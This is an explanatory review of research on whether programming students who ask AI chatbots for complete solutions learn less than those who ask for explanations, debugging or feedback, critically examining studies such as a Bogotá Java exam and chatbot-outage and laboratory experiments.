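# Do programming students who ask AI chatbots for answers learn less than those who ask for explanations or debugging help?

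## The claim and the first attempt to test it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and able to answer typed requests with prose or working code. Programming students use them a great deal. In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) surveyed students in a first-year course at the University of Tartu in Estonia, and 87.8% of respondents had used a chatbot for the course at least once.

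Students send chatbots roughly four types of message. In a solution request, the student asks for the code or answer the exercise requires. In an explanation request, the student asks what a concept, a line of code or an error message means, or why something works. In a debugging request, the student already has code and asks the chatbot to find, fix or rule out an error in it. In a feedback request, the student shows their own attempt and asks for comments rather than a replacement.

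Many teachers and researchers believe that how much a student learns depends on whether the student mostly asks AI chatbots for answers or for explanations and debugging help. In August 2025, Rojas-Galeano, Tejada and Marmolejo-Ramos turned this belief into a hypothesis in *Between Tool and Trouble*. They expected students who see AI assistants "primarily as answer providers" to engage superficially and report weaker conceptual understanding. They expected students who see them as learning facilitators or debugging aids to use them more reflectively and grasp the core ideas of programming better. They tried to test this on a class of 20 in Bogotá, Colombia, but the attempt did not work. Explaining why requires a few ideas from research on learning.

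### What a chatbot can do with an exercise

Solution requests are a worry only if the chatbot can provide the solution, and for introductory courses it can. Lepp and Kaimre gave five chatbots the tests from Tartu's Java course in object-oriented programming, a style in which the programmer builds a program out of "classes" that each combine data with the operations on it. The researchers pasted in the tests unchanged, in Estonian, and an instructor marked each chatbot's first answer by the same scheme as the students' work.

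The first test is worth 16 points. Across three versions, Gemini and Claude averaged 16 and ChatGPT and DeepSeek averaged 15.75, compared with 14.61 for the 285 students. Microsoft's Copilot averaged only 10.67 because a stray quotation mark stopped one of its three programs from compiling, so it could not run, and the course gives zero for that. On the final exam, all five chatbots beat the student average of 26.9 out of 33. ChatGPT scored 31.01, up from 23.82 for the version a year earlier, so the chatbots students have now would probably score at least as well as these did.

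Surprisingly, the chatbots were generally better at writing whole programs than at answering short questions about concepts, such as what Java requires of an abstract class. Still, a student who pastes in a beginner's exercise without reading it can usually expect close to full marks.

### Performance with the chatbot and without it

A good homework mark is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it used to be. Assisted performance is how well a student does while the chatbot is available. Unaided performance is how well the same student does on a later test without it, and is the better measure of learning. The gap between the two existed before chatbots. *Generativism* (2026), an essay on learning theory, cites Soderstrom and Bjork's 2015 argument that current performance is an unreliable guide to durable learning, because conditions that improve immediate results often produce no lasting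 change. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for work done with AI.

An experiment outside programming shows how researchers can measure unaided performance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with access to AI randomly assigned. All the students then took one test immediately and another a week later, both without AI. In the March 2026 version of the paper, they reported a gain of 0.25 standard deviations from AI access.

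A standard deviation (SD) measures how far scores typically fall from their average, and researchers use it to compare effects across tests with different scales. The SD on the Tartu exam was 3.62 points, so an effect of 0.25 SD would be about 0.9 points out of 33. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

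The content of the unaided test also matters. Conceptual understanding means being able to explain why code works, predict what it does and apply the idea to a new problem. One question in the Tartu exam shows how this differs from having a program that runs. A short program receives the numbers 1 and 2 and should print 0.5 on the screen but doesn't, and the student has to judge which of several suggested causes apply. To answer well, the student must know that Java drops the fractional part when it divides one whole number by another, so the result is 0, and notice that an earlier line sends all the program's output to a file.

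### Two kinds of help-seeking

The usual terms for better and worse requests for help come from Sharon Nelson-Le Gall, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh. She proposed them in 1981, when much of her field treated asking for help as a sign of dependence. She thought that asking could be a skill, and that children who never ask may stay stuck. *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (Nelson-Le Gall, 1985) restates her distinction between executive and instrumental help-seeking. In executive help-seeking, "the student's intention is to have someone else solve a problem", so a ready-made solution suits the request. In instrumental help-seeking, learners ask only for the amount and type of help they need to solve the problem themselves, such as a hint or an explanation.

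*LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) gives a clear example of executive help-seeking: "Can you just give me the answer to this problem?"

Researchers who apply Nelson-Le Gall's account to chat logs can easily overlook two parts of it. She defined the kinds of help-seeking by the student's intention, which a message may not reveal. She also thought that a request for help should be judged differently depending on whether the student could readily do the task alone or the goal was out of reach. She conceded that some problems call for executive help, and objected mainly to continued reliance on it.

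Studies differ on where debugging requests belong in this scheme. Rojas-Galeano and colleagues placed "debugging aids" on the good side of their hypothesis. In *Unpacking Vibe Coding*, Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) sorted the chat messages of 110 students on a university AI course. They counted a message that presented an error as instrumental if the student asked a question about it, and as executive otherwise. That distinction seems sensible, but it means that a student who "uses AI for debugging" could fall into either category.

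### Purpose, request and mental work

The Bogotá hypothesis links how a student sees the assistant directly to what the student understands. At least three separate things come between the two: the purpose the student states, the request they send, and the mental work they then do.

Suppose a student writes on a questionnaire that she uses chatbots for debugging. She pastes an exercise and her broken program into a chatbot, types "make it work", and gets back a complete corrected program. She can copy it over her own, handing the tool the mental work she would otherwise have done herself, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. Or she can compare the two programs, find the line that changed and work out why it had to, in which case she still does a good part of the debugging. Her stated purpose and her message to the chatbot are the same in both cases.

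Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RelianceScope*, compared how students ask a chatbot for help with how they use its replies. They watched 79 students on a web-programming course build a small to-do application with a chatbot's help, and divided the conversations into 427 segments, each about one piece of knowledge. They gave each segment two grades. The first was for how the student asked, ranging from passing on the instructions, through posing a specific question, to specifying the kind of help wanted, such as a hint. The second was for how the student used the reply, ranging from copying or only reading it, through correcting and customising it, to building something of their own from it.

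Students who asked in a more engaged way also tended to use the replies in a more engaged way, but the association was weak (0.092, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). On a ten-point test afterwards, students scored lower if they more often asked a specific question and then used the reply passively (regression coefficient −0.615), and higher if they more often asked passively and then built their own code from the reply (+0.371).

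In this class, students who made a lazy request but then did real work seemed to do better than those who asked a careful question and copied the reply. The result is fragile because the other seven combinations showed no clear relation to scores and the average on the final test was already 9 out of 10. Jin and colleagues declined to draw firm conclusions about which patterns work best. Still, the result suggests that a log of requests, let alone a questionnaire about purposes, can miss what matters most for learning, which is what students do with the reply.

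### The Bogotá exam

Rojas-Galeano and colleagues ran their study as part of a real exam at the District University of Bogotá in the first semester of 2025. The 20 undergraduates were taking an introductory Java course and had all programmed before. The study took three class periods over three successive weeks.

In the first session, each student had 90 minutes to write a program that manages a cinema's listings. The program had to start with a list of films, show them in dialog windows, let the user add new ones, and use inheritance, in which one class takes on the features of another. Students could use any AI assistant they liked.

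A week later the students returned for a 30-minute exam without AI, with the computers offline and their phones face down on the desks. Each student had to add a small, randomly assigned extension to their own program. *New Kid in the Classroom* (Rojas-Galeano, 2025), a companion paper on what is evidently the same class and exam, lists ten of these extensions, including displaying the longest event, listing all events shorter than 90 minutes, and restoring the listings after someone has cleared them. In the third week the students filled in an anonymous survey.

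This exam format is clever because students who let the chatbot write their program must now work with code they may never have properly read. The task is also small enough that students who know the code should manage it.

Students rated their use of AI in the first session at 3.15 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average agreement was 3.65 that AI had made them faster and 3.25 that it had helped them understand the concepts. Students who reported using AI more also tended to report a greater gain in speed (rank correlation 0.64), but Rojas-Galeano found no statistically significant link between reported use and reported understanding.

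Seven students answered clearly that they had understood the code the AI produced. Others said they understood most of it or had asked the assistant to explain. One admitted that they had just wanted a working program and "didn't stop to understand it piece by piece".

The second session went less well. Only three of the 20 said they had been completely able to solve the extension without AI, and over half chose "moderately". Six said they had trouble with Java's syntax and functions, and three described gaps in their grasp of basic concepts. One of them wrote, "You think you understood how the code worked," but found when creating it alone that they had not.

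### Why it could not test the hypothesis

These results describe the class as a whole. The hypothesis compares students who ask the assistant for answers with those who ask it for explanations or debugging help, and Rojas-Galeano and colleagues did not divide the class into these groups. In the survey, students could tick several answers to a question about what they had used AI for. They ticked debugging most often, alongside code explanation and code generation. Neither paper relates those answers to students' understanding or to their work in the second session.

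The statistical models instead compared students who rated their own programming as basic with students who rated it as average. These were log-linear models, which test whether the counts in a table are consistent with its factors being unrelated. The factors were the rating a student gave, the question being rated and the student's proficiency. For the four questions about AI use and its benefits, a model with no links among the factors fitted acceptably (p = 0.39). For the two questions about the unaided session, it fitted badly (G² = 24.38, p = 0.02), which hints at some link among the three factors.

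Rojas-Galeano and colleagues took another significant result as evidence of a link between proficiency and question. This seems to be a misreading, because a low p-value in these models means a bad fit, and adding the link left G² unchanged at 24.38. The fit could hardly have changed if basic and average programmers all answered both questions. The apparent mistake matters little, since the researchers called this whole part of the analysis inconclusive and it did not include purpose.

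Splitting the class by purpose would not have solved the study's problems. With two groups of ten, researchers have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, roughly five times the effect in Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment. A split also would not have dealt with selection, the possibility that students who choose one kind of use were already different from those who choose another.

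The outcome measures were also weak. Students reported their own understanding and ability to work alone. Rojas-Galeano states that measuring program correctness was not the main aim, and neither paper reports marks for the extensions. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could later match students' answers to their programs.

The students' answers were also hard to trust. They rated their AI use as moderate, although instructors had seen widespread and enthusiastic reliance on it, and they rated the second task as moderately difficult, although they visibly struggled with it. Students who misjudged how much they used AI may well have misjudged what they used it for.

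Even the struggle in the second session is hard to interpret. All 20 students had access to AI in the first session, so there was no similar class without it to compare them with. One student explained a lack of confidence in the unaided session by saying "I don't know Java", so some of the trouble may have had little to do with chatbots.

The finding closest to the hypothesis is that students who actively modified and adapted the AI's code reported better understanding, though this did not consistently lead to stronger work on their own. Students can adapt code whatever their purpose in asking for it, so this finding is about mental work rather than purpose. The study also relied mostly on reported understanding, which in this case did not consistently match unaided performance.

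Rojas-Galeano and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their findings "partially confirm this hypothesis". As support, they reported that students generally found AI helpful at the start and then struggled to apply what they knew without it. That would be just as true if students' purpose in using AI made no difference to their learning, so the hypothesis remained untested.

Researchers at the University of Maribor in Slovenia had already published a more direct test in May 2024, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education*. Its 32 students spent nine weeks on assignments with AI allowed, then completed one without it. They rated separately how much they had used language models to generate code, to get explanations and to debug, and the researchers compared each rating with final grades. The researchers had also made the opposite prediction about debugging, expecting it to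 go with lower grades, just as they expected of code generation.

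## What students ask chatbots for

The Bogotá and Maribor researchers asked students what they had used AI for. Other researchers collect the messages students send or record their screens while they work, and each of these three methods leaves out different information.

### Surveys, chat logs and screen recordings

For *How Novice Programmers Use and Experience ChatGPT when Solving Programming Exercises*, Scholl and Kiesler (2024) surveyed 298 students in a first-year course at Goethe University Frankfurt. They asked how often, for how long and for what purposes the students had used ChatGPT on one exercise sheet. Reported uses ranged from accepting generated solutions to critical back-and-forth with ChatGPT. But the sheet told students to use ChatGPT, so the survey can't show what they would have done without that instruction.

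Surveys also depend on students knowing and admitting what they did, and the Bogotá students seem to have under-reported their use. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) asked students what share of a project's code was their own and compared their answers with the project's change history, where they had to declare whether AI had written each change. Among the 15 students who made these declarations, the two measures had almost no correlation (0.02).

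For *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026; SRL means self-regulated learning), Ma, Li and colleagues gave 166 students in a Japanese introductory Python course a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o and logged every message. The log doesn't cover help from other chatbots, classmates or web searches. They analysed only the 71 students who had sent at least five messages, and dropped messages that were unrelated to the course or sent outside the exercise period. This left only 1,290 of the 3,649 messages in the results.

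Logs that students keep themselves have larger gaps. Pinto and colleagues required 18 pairs of students to save every AI session, but three pairs saved none, and only 48% of the changes made by AI fell within two hours of a saved session.

Screen recordings show what students do between messages. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) recorded 19 students who thought aloud while they built a web application with AI. The students kept testing the application and rarely opened its code, which would not have appeared in a chat log. But each session took two hours with a researcher present, so samples are small, and students may behave better than they would alone the night before a deadline.

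### Four requests about one exercise

Suppose a student has to write a Python program that adds up the even numbers in a list. For the list 3, 4, 7, 10 it should print 14, but her first attempt prints 10:

```python
total = 0
for n in numbers:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        total = n
print(total)
```

The fourth line replaces the total with each even number instead of adding the number to it, so the program prints the last even number in the list. She could send a chatbot any of these messages:

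- A solution request: "Write a Python loop that adds up the even numbers in a list."
- An explanation request: "What does n % 2 == 0 mean?"
- A debugging request: "This prints 10 but it should print 14. Fix it."
- A feedback request: "Here's my attempt. What do you think of the approach? Please don't rewrite it."

A student who pastes her code and types "why doesn't this work?" is literally asking for an explanation, but she may just want a program that works. In a small exercise, explaining the bug is also nearly the same as giving her the fix. Once she knows that the fourth line overwrites the total, for example, she more or less knows what to change.

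Students' requests can be hard to classify, as *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (Rahe and Maalej, 2025) shows. In late 2023, the researchers gave 37 students in an introductory Java course in Hamburg an exercise and optional access to a chatbot running GPT-3.5. Of the 37, 23 used the chatbot, sending 177 messages. The researchers labelled 12 messages (6.8%) as requests for an explanation, but five of those asked "what is wrong with this code?" after an error. Counting those five as requests for a fix would have lowered the share to about 4%. The two labellers, working separately, at first agreed on only 72% of messages.

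Some messages contain no request. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) covers 304 interactions in an introductory Python course, 31 of which consisted of code alone. One student in the Japanese course sent seven messages about a single exercise, and six were just code. Ma and colleagues labelled some of the six as requests to check code and others as requests to correct it, apparently according to whether the code would run. That rule is sensible, but it reflects the state of the program more than the student's intention, on which Nelson-Le Gall's distinction depends. Their labellers agreed on 92.7% of messages, but they could have applied the same rule consistently and still misjudged what a student wanted.

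The chatbot's replies make these categories even harder to separate. In Hamburg, 97% of the replies that contained a solution also explained it. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined both students' requests and the chatbot's replies in a sample of 2,782 exchanges from 2023 to 2025. Replies contained complete solution code 80% of the time when students asked for a correction, 66.5% when they asked only whether their code was right, and 6.9% when they asked about concepts.

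### What the logs contain

In the 2026 Japanese log, most messages concerned code that students had already written. Ma and colleagues classed 67.0% of the 1,290 messages as debugging, 16.8% as implementation, 14.6% as conceptual and 1.6% as reflective (questions about understanding or improving working code). But in half of the debugging messages, students asked what an error message meant, which is at least partly a request for an explanation. The table shows the researchers' finer categories next to the four types of request.

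| What the student asked for | Share of messages | Closest type of request |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of an error message | 33.8% | Explanation or debugging |
| A correction of broken code | 21.4% | Debugging |
| An explanation of a concept or of syntax | 13.2% | Explanation |
| A check of whether code is right | 11.8% | Debugging or feedback |
| Code for the task | 8.5% | Solution |
| How to implement a particular function | 8.3% | Solution or explanation |
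| Four rarer kinds, such as examples or improvements | 3.0% | Mostly explanation |

If questions about error messages count as explanation requests, explanation requests make up about half of the log and debugging requests make up a third. So a statement like "students mostly use AI for debugging" depends heavily on how those questions are classified. Outright requests for code make up less than a tenth of the log either way.

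The 2025 study also found that debugging and checking dominated. I would not count it as separate confirmation, though.

 Both studies come from the same team and evidently the same Python course, and some of the classes seem to overlap.

Results differ in other courses, partly because researchers sort messages differently. In *Analysis of Types of Inquiries in Student-AI Interaction*, Amoozadeh and Alipour (2026) sorted 830 messages from 72 students in a second-year C++ course in the United States, using a scheme from tutoring research that divides questions into 18 types by form. About 22% of messages asked how to do something, 20% stated confusion or trouble without asking a question, 19% asked for confirmation and 11% were commands such as "Fix this code." The scheme has no debugging category, and a student with a broken program could have sent any of these four types of message.

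In the course with its own AI tutor, students most often asked for an explanation of a concept. This was the largest of 12 categories, with 61 of the 304 interactions. The result may reflect the tool as much as the students, since people probably ask a course tutor different things than they ask a general chatbot.

In the 2023 Hamburg figures, Rahe and Maalej classed 62% of messages as code generation and 38% as support, which covers hints, information and explanations. This split may make students look keener on answers than they were, because code generation includes requests to fix a failed solution, which most other researchers would call debugging. These requests were the most common kind of message. Rahe and Maalej had also chosen an exercise that GPT-3.5 would usually get wrong. Only 8.8% of its 80 solutions to the main problem worked, so students often had broken code to send back,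 and two of them sent 13 requests for a fix each.

Of the 23 Hamburg students who used the chatbot, 17 asked it for the solution at least once. A log can therefore contain few solution requests per student even when most students have made at least one.

### How requests change during a session

Many conversations are too short for students to switch from one kind of request to another. In the 2026 Japanese log, 337 of the 635 conversations about a single task (53%) consisted of one message.

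When students wrote again, they often made the same kind of request. In the 2025 study, a debugging message had a 49% chance of being followed by another. The 2026 log contains 80 conversations with at least three debugging messages in a row. In these, students averaged 5.1 messages and 11.9 code submissions, compared with 4.8 submissions in one-message conversations. Task scores were about the same in both kinds of conversation, as one would expect in a course where students could resubmit until their code passed.

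The student who sent seven messages was in one of these loops. The exercise was to print a sentence with quotation marks around part of it. The student changed a quotation mark or a space, pasted the code into the chat, read the reply and changed something else. Six submissions failed and the seventh passed. The student never asked how Python handles quotation marks inside a piece of text, which was the problem.

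In a confirmation loop, the student keeps asking whether the code is right. The Japanese log contains some evidence of these loops, since one request for a check followed another far more often than chance would predict. This is a little surprising, because the course had software that automatically tested every submission. Amoozadeh and Alipour also mention "recurring verification loops" in their introduction, but they give no count. In their description, students tended to stay longest in statements, commands and how-to questions, and the share of requests for confirmation fell from 20% in the first lab session to 17% in the second. Confirmation loops probably do occur, but neither study shows how common they are.

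Students who first ask for other help can also end up asking for the answer. In Hamburg, ten of the 23 chatbot users first asked a general question about a concept, four asked for a hint and nine asked for the solution. By the end, 17 had asked for the solution, including at least eight who had started with something else. Many then got stuck in a cycle of submitting wrong code from the chatbot and asking it for a fix. A chatbot that solved the exercise correctly would have ended this cycle, but only by giving them the answer.

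Students seem to drift towards understanding less often. One student in the Japanese course asked about a line of code and received an example that used the name "input_str". The student asked whether that name was required, learned that it wasn't, and wrote a version with a different one. Ma and colleagues grouped this conversation with others in which students moved between kinds of help in less predictable ways. The group contained only 39 of the 635 conversations (6%). In another 57 (9%), students started with a conceptual question and most often went on to debugging.

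Whether students' requests change over a semester is less clear. In the C++ course, students most often opened the first session by saying they were having trouble and the second, two weeks later, by asking how to do something. But the second task covered harder material, only 25 students attended both sessions, and the overall shift in question types was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

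### What students value and what they send

In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked 90 students and 50 educators how much students learn from different kinds of request. Both groups rated code generation lowest for learning. Yet 68% of the students preferred direct help to hints and other indirect support, compared with 38% of the educators.

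These answers don't necessarily conflict, because a student can believe that ready-made code teaches little and still want it when stuck. Direct help can also mean a corrected line rather than a whole program.

Survey respondents gave some of their highest ratings to questions about what a task means and requests for examples, but these make up just 1.2% and 0.2% of the 2026 Japanese log. They gave relatively low ratings to questions about error messages, the most common request in the log. Ratings and requests seem to match better for code generation, which respondents rated lowest and students in the log requested fairly rarely. The comparison is rough because the respondents were mostly in the United States and were not the students in the log. Still, it makes sense that students would ask about whatever is blocking them at that moment, such as an error message.

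### Coding agents

With an ordinary chatbot, the student has to copy code between the chat and the exercise. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex can read and edit the files in the student's project, run the program, and take many steps after a single message.

Pinto and colleagues studied an elective course in which students had to use AI agents. The students worked in 18 pairs, and each pair had one week, starting in late September 2026, to build an application with at least 100,000 lines of code. Most students were close to graduating. Of the 33 who answered a survey, 94% had already used AI to write code, but only 21% had let an agent carry out tasks on its own.

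Agents made 76% of the recorded changes to the projects. To keep students in charge of the design, the course required a written specification of each part before its code, but agents wrote at least 69% of these specifications. The saved sessions contain 741 messages with a median length of 15 words, and 13% had three words or fewer, such as "continue".

A message like "continue" doesn't fit any of the four types well. It is closest to a solution request, but the student no longer says what the solution should be and only approves the next step. The assignment encouraged such messages because nobody could write 100,000 lines by hand in a week. These figures therefore don't show how students would use agents by choice.

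Students also relied on agents for whole tasks in a much smaller project. In an experiment reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 27 computer science students built a simple browser game with an agent. Of their 152 messages, 79% copied the task's requirements and under 5% asked for an explanation. Only 4% were about debugging, perhaps because the agent's code mostly worked.

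Geng and colleagues saw far more debugging when students built larger applications with the Replit agent, but this differed from debugging with a chatbot because students tried out the application, described what was wrong on the screen and let the agent find the cause. Replit doesn't show the code by default, and students seldom opened it. Students in an introductory course were also less likely than advanced students to tell the agent which feature or part of the program they meant.

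An agent can also turn a question into finished work. One student in Pinto's course asked, "I need 100k lines of code. What do I have to do?" The agent suggested generating the code automatically and wrote a script to do it. That script and its output made up 99.5% of the project's lines, and the application used none of them.

After making a request, students who work with agents decide how much of the agent's work to read. In Balepur's experiment, students could accept the agent's edits file by file, accept them all at once, change or reject them, or send the next message, which accepted them automatically. They accepted everything with one click about half of the time and accepted edits file by file 14% of the time. The students in Pinto's course reported reading a median of 30% of the generated code before adding it to their projects.

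## Asking for the solution

A student who asks a chatbot for the solution gives it some of the work the exercise was supposed to make her do. How much this reduces her learning should depend on which work she hands over and what she does with the time she saves.

### What the student skips

The earlier exercise about adding up the even numbers in a list doesn't mention loops or running totals. Without a chatbot, the student has to plan a program that goes through the list one number at a time, checks whether each number is even, and keeps a total as it goes.

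She then has to recall how to write this in Python. She needs the form of a loop and a way to test for even numbers, such as `n % 2 == 0`, which checks whether dividing `n` by 2 leaves no remainder. Recalling this is slow for a beginner, but it is part of how she learns it. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, note that people often remember material longer if they had to produce it or retrieve it from memory.

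Next she writes a first attempt, for which she has to decide what she thinks each line does. She includes the line `total = n`, and the program prints 10 when she expects 14. The error is useful because it shows her that she has misunderstood something. To fix it, she has to follow the loop through the list, notice that the total goes from 4 to 10 instead of 14, and change the line to `total = total + n`.

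If she asks a chatbot for the whole program, she skips all of this. She can still learn by studying the answer, but she doesn't have to study it, and she may never find out that she would have written `total = n`.

Students can also ask for only part of the solution. *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, 2023) studied 33 learners aged 10 to 17 who were teaching themselves Python with a code generator based on OpenAI's Codex. Some asked for an entire program with one prompt. Others divided the problem into parts and had the generator write each part, so they still did the planning. Those who used a single prompt scored highest on the tasks where they could use the generator, but lowest on the follow-up tasks where they had to modify code. The learners chose their own approach, though, so the ones who asked for everything at once may have been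 weaker to begin with.

Some effort gets in the way of learning. According to cognitive load theory, people can only process a little new information at a time, so a student who has to decode confusing instructions has less capacity left for the material itself. Asking a chatbot to write the code could spare her that effort, along with the effort that would have helped her learn.

It also saves time, which she could spend on another exercise. Contractor and Reyes therefore distinguish how long students study from how much they learn per minute. To isolate learning per minute, they gave everyone the same amount of time, but students doing homework can stop early.

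The time savings can be large. *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver, 2025) compared two sections of a first-year C course, with 27 students in total. One section had ChatGPT for the first assignment and the other had it for the second. The first assignment took students about 8 minutes with ChatGPT and 40 without it, and the second took 14 minutes with it and 32 without. On questions about the concepts afterwards, the sections' total scores didn't differ significantly for the first assignment, and the section with ChatGPT did better for the second (p = 0.046). The sections were small, students weren't randomly assigned to them, and they could use ChatGPT however they liked, so the study is better evidence about time than about the effects of asking for solutions.

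### Homework during ChatGPT outages

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024; substantially revised in 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure how much learning students lose by asking for solutions. It combines a field study with two laboratory experiments.

The field study followed 113 master's students at a European university through two nearly identical data science courses in the spring of 2023. Their Python homework had 65 questions in one course and 55 in the other. Students could try each question as often as they liked, and an online system graded every attempt immediately.

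The researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they had the model behind it at the time answer each question 50 times and measured how closely each student's final code resembled the nearest answer. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many character insertions, deletions, replacements or swaps it takes to turn one piece of code into the other.

They then compared each student's results across questions, adjusting for question difficulty. Students scored 0.18 higher on a question, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they handed in a fully ChatGPT-like answer. But they scored about 0.018 lower for each such answer they had handed in on earlier questions. After ten such answers, the loss would cancel out the gain from using ChatGPT again.

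Similarity to ChatGPT's code is only a rough measure of ChatGPT use. There are few sensible ways to write a short beginner's program, so a good student may well write what ChatGPT would have written. Lehmann and colleagues therefore looked at ChatGPT's outages, which students didn't choose and presumably couldn't predict. A student working on a question during an outage was less likely to hand in ChatGPT's code, for reasons unrelated to her ability. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument, and the researchers used it to estimate how the part of ChatGPT use that depended on outages affected later grades.

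With this method, each earlier ChatGPT-like answer lowered the current grade by 0.06 (p = 0.002), more than three times the first estimate. The immediate benefit was no longer statistically significant.

This larger estimate is hard to believe. It implies that ten ChatGPT-like answers would lower a student's grade by 0.6, in courses where the average homework grade was 0.95. The estimate is probably this large because outages had too little influence on students' accumulated use of ChatGPT. The F-statistic for that relationship was 5.6, and researchers usually want at least 10. When an instrument is this weak, chance patterns can produce large and misleading estimates.

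The outage data also look odd. In the 2024 version's summary statistics, the student with the most exposure worked through about 230 hours of outages, but no student spent more than about 119 hours on the questions. Perhaps the researchers counted overlapping outages twice.

Another problem is that students did the later homework unsupervised and could use ChatGPT for it, so their grades don't measure unaided performance. The field study gives reason to suspect that asking for solutions harms learning, but the experiments test unaided performance directly.

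### Two experiments

Lehmann and colleagues ran both experiments in June 2024 in a laboratory at a German university. The subjects were students, most of whom had never programmed in Python. They took a 20-question programming test, spent 45 minutes learning from up to 24 exercises, and then took a second, similar test. Each exercise came with an explanation of a concept and an example. Subjects received 10 euros plus 1 euro for each question they solved on the second test.

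The researchers randomly gave about half of the subjects a chat window during the 45 minutes. It connected them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that could solve every exercise when given the exercise's full description. Nobody had a chatbot during the tests.

The first experiment had 107 subjects. While it was running, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's software blocked copying and pasting, which they hadn't intended. Subjects who wanted a solution had to retype the exercise, and several instead typed an inaccurate summary and got wrong code back. So the researchers ran a second experiment with 69 new subjects and allowed copying and pasting. The table shows the average number of questions or exercises that each group solved.

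| | First experiment, no chatbot | First experiment, chatbot | Second experiment, no chatbot | Second experiment, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test (of 20) | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Exercises (of 24) | 15.1 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 18.0 |
| Final test (of 20) | 7.9 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 |

The groups with a chatbot did better on the final test, but they had also started ahead. In the 2025 version of the paper, Lehmann and colleagues found no significant effect of chatbot access on final test scores in either experiment.

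The 2024 version was more positive. It reported that in the second experiment, subjects with access to the chatbot improved by 1.89 more questions than those without it (p = 0.033), after adjusting for gender, prior experience and first test score. For the 2025 version, the researchers also adjusted for variables such as average grades and age, and the benefit was no longer significant. The group with the chatbot happened to have better grades, which probably explains part of the change. The experiment had only 69 subjects, and its result evidently depended on which adjustments the researchers made.

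Experiments of this size can produce a null result even if the chatbot had an effect. In the second experiment, for example, the researchers estimated a benefit of 0.92 questions when they left out the two people who had never used the chatbot. The standard error was 0.94, so the data are compatible with a small loss or with a gain of well over two questions.

### More exercises, but less from each

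Access could also make no difference on average because it helps in one way and hurts in another. Lehmann and colleagues concluded this from comparing the two experiments.

When subjects could copy and paste, they sent the chatbot an average of 7.5 messages instead of 4.5, and the share of messages that asked for a solution rose from 42% to 64%. That comes to about three extra solution requests per person. The number of explanation requests didn't rise.

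In the second experiment, subjects sent 42% of their solution requests before trying the exercise themselves. A quarter of the subjects had the chatbot solve more than a third of the exercises. Two wrote afterwards that they hadn't learned anything because they had relied on it too much.

To see how copying and pasting affected learning, the researchers looked only at the 94 subjects who had a chatbot, 56 in the first experiment and 38 in the second. They divided the effect on the final test into two parts, which they called volume and understanding. Volume is how many exercises a subject completed in the 45 minutes. Understanding is how well the subject did on the final test compared with others who had completed the same number of exercises.

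Subjects with copy and paste completed 1.73 more exercises than those without it. Each extra exercise was associated with 0.669 more questions solved on the final test, so the extra exercises accounted for a gain of about 1.16 questions (1.73 × 0.669). But among subjects who had completed the same number of exercises, those with copy and paste solved 1.41 fewer questions. The net effect was a loss of about 0.25 questions out of 20, or only about 0.05 standard deviations, since final scores in these groups had an SD of about five questions.

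The researchers estimated that, among students who had made equal progress through the exercises, each solution request was associated with 0.312 fewer correct answers on the final test, and each explanation request with 0.249 more. Without holding progress equal, the estimates were 0.195 fewer correct answers per solution request and about no difference per explanation request.

The gap between the two sets of figures comes from the time that requests save or use up. If each exercise was again worth 0.669 questions, subjects completed only about one more exercise for every six solution requests. That seems low, since each request could produce a finished answer. Perhaps subjects often asked for solutions to exercises they would have solved alone, or the subjects who asked most would have been the slowest without them. Subjects completed about one fewer exercise for every three explanation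 requests, which makes sense because reading an explanation takes time and leaves the exercise unsolved.

On these figures, explanation requests are better than solution requests mainly because they don't lower scores. A student who sent five solution requests would solve about one fewer question on the final test than a similar student who sent none, while five explanation requests would make little difference to her score.

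### Does the trade-off hold up?

The trade-off is plausible, because students who ask for the solution may skip the work that helps them learn. But the evidence that they understand less is weaker than it looks.

The researchers preregistered plans to study whether access to a chatbot helps or harms learning overall. They decided later to separate volume from understanding, in what they call exploratory analyses. Such analyses can include many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance.

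Copy and paste also wasn't randomly assigned. Nobody in the first experiment had it and everyone in the second did, so any difference between the two sets of people could look like an effect of copy and paste. This may be a problem, because the table shows that the subjects without a chatbot, who had little use for copy and paste, did worse in the second experiment too (6.8 questions on the final test, compared with 7.9 in the first).

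A fairer test compares each chatbot group with the group in the same experiment that had no chatbot. Among students who had made equal progress, chatbot access lowered final scores by 0.28 questions in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. These effects differ by only 0.37 questions, about a quarter of the original difference of 1.41.

The gap shrinks even more on another of the researchers' measures, the share of final test questions a subject solved on topics they had covered in the exercises. Among subjects with a chatbot, copy and paste lowered this share by 8.5 percentage points (p = 0.086). But when the researchers compared subjects with the control group in the same experiment, access to the chatbot lowered the share by nearly the same amount in both experiments (3.4 points in the first and 3.6 in the second).

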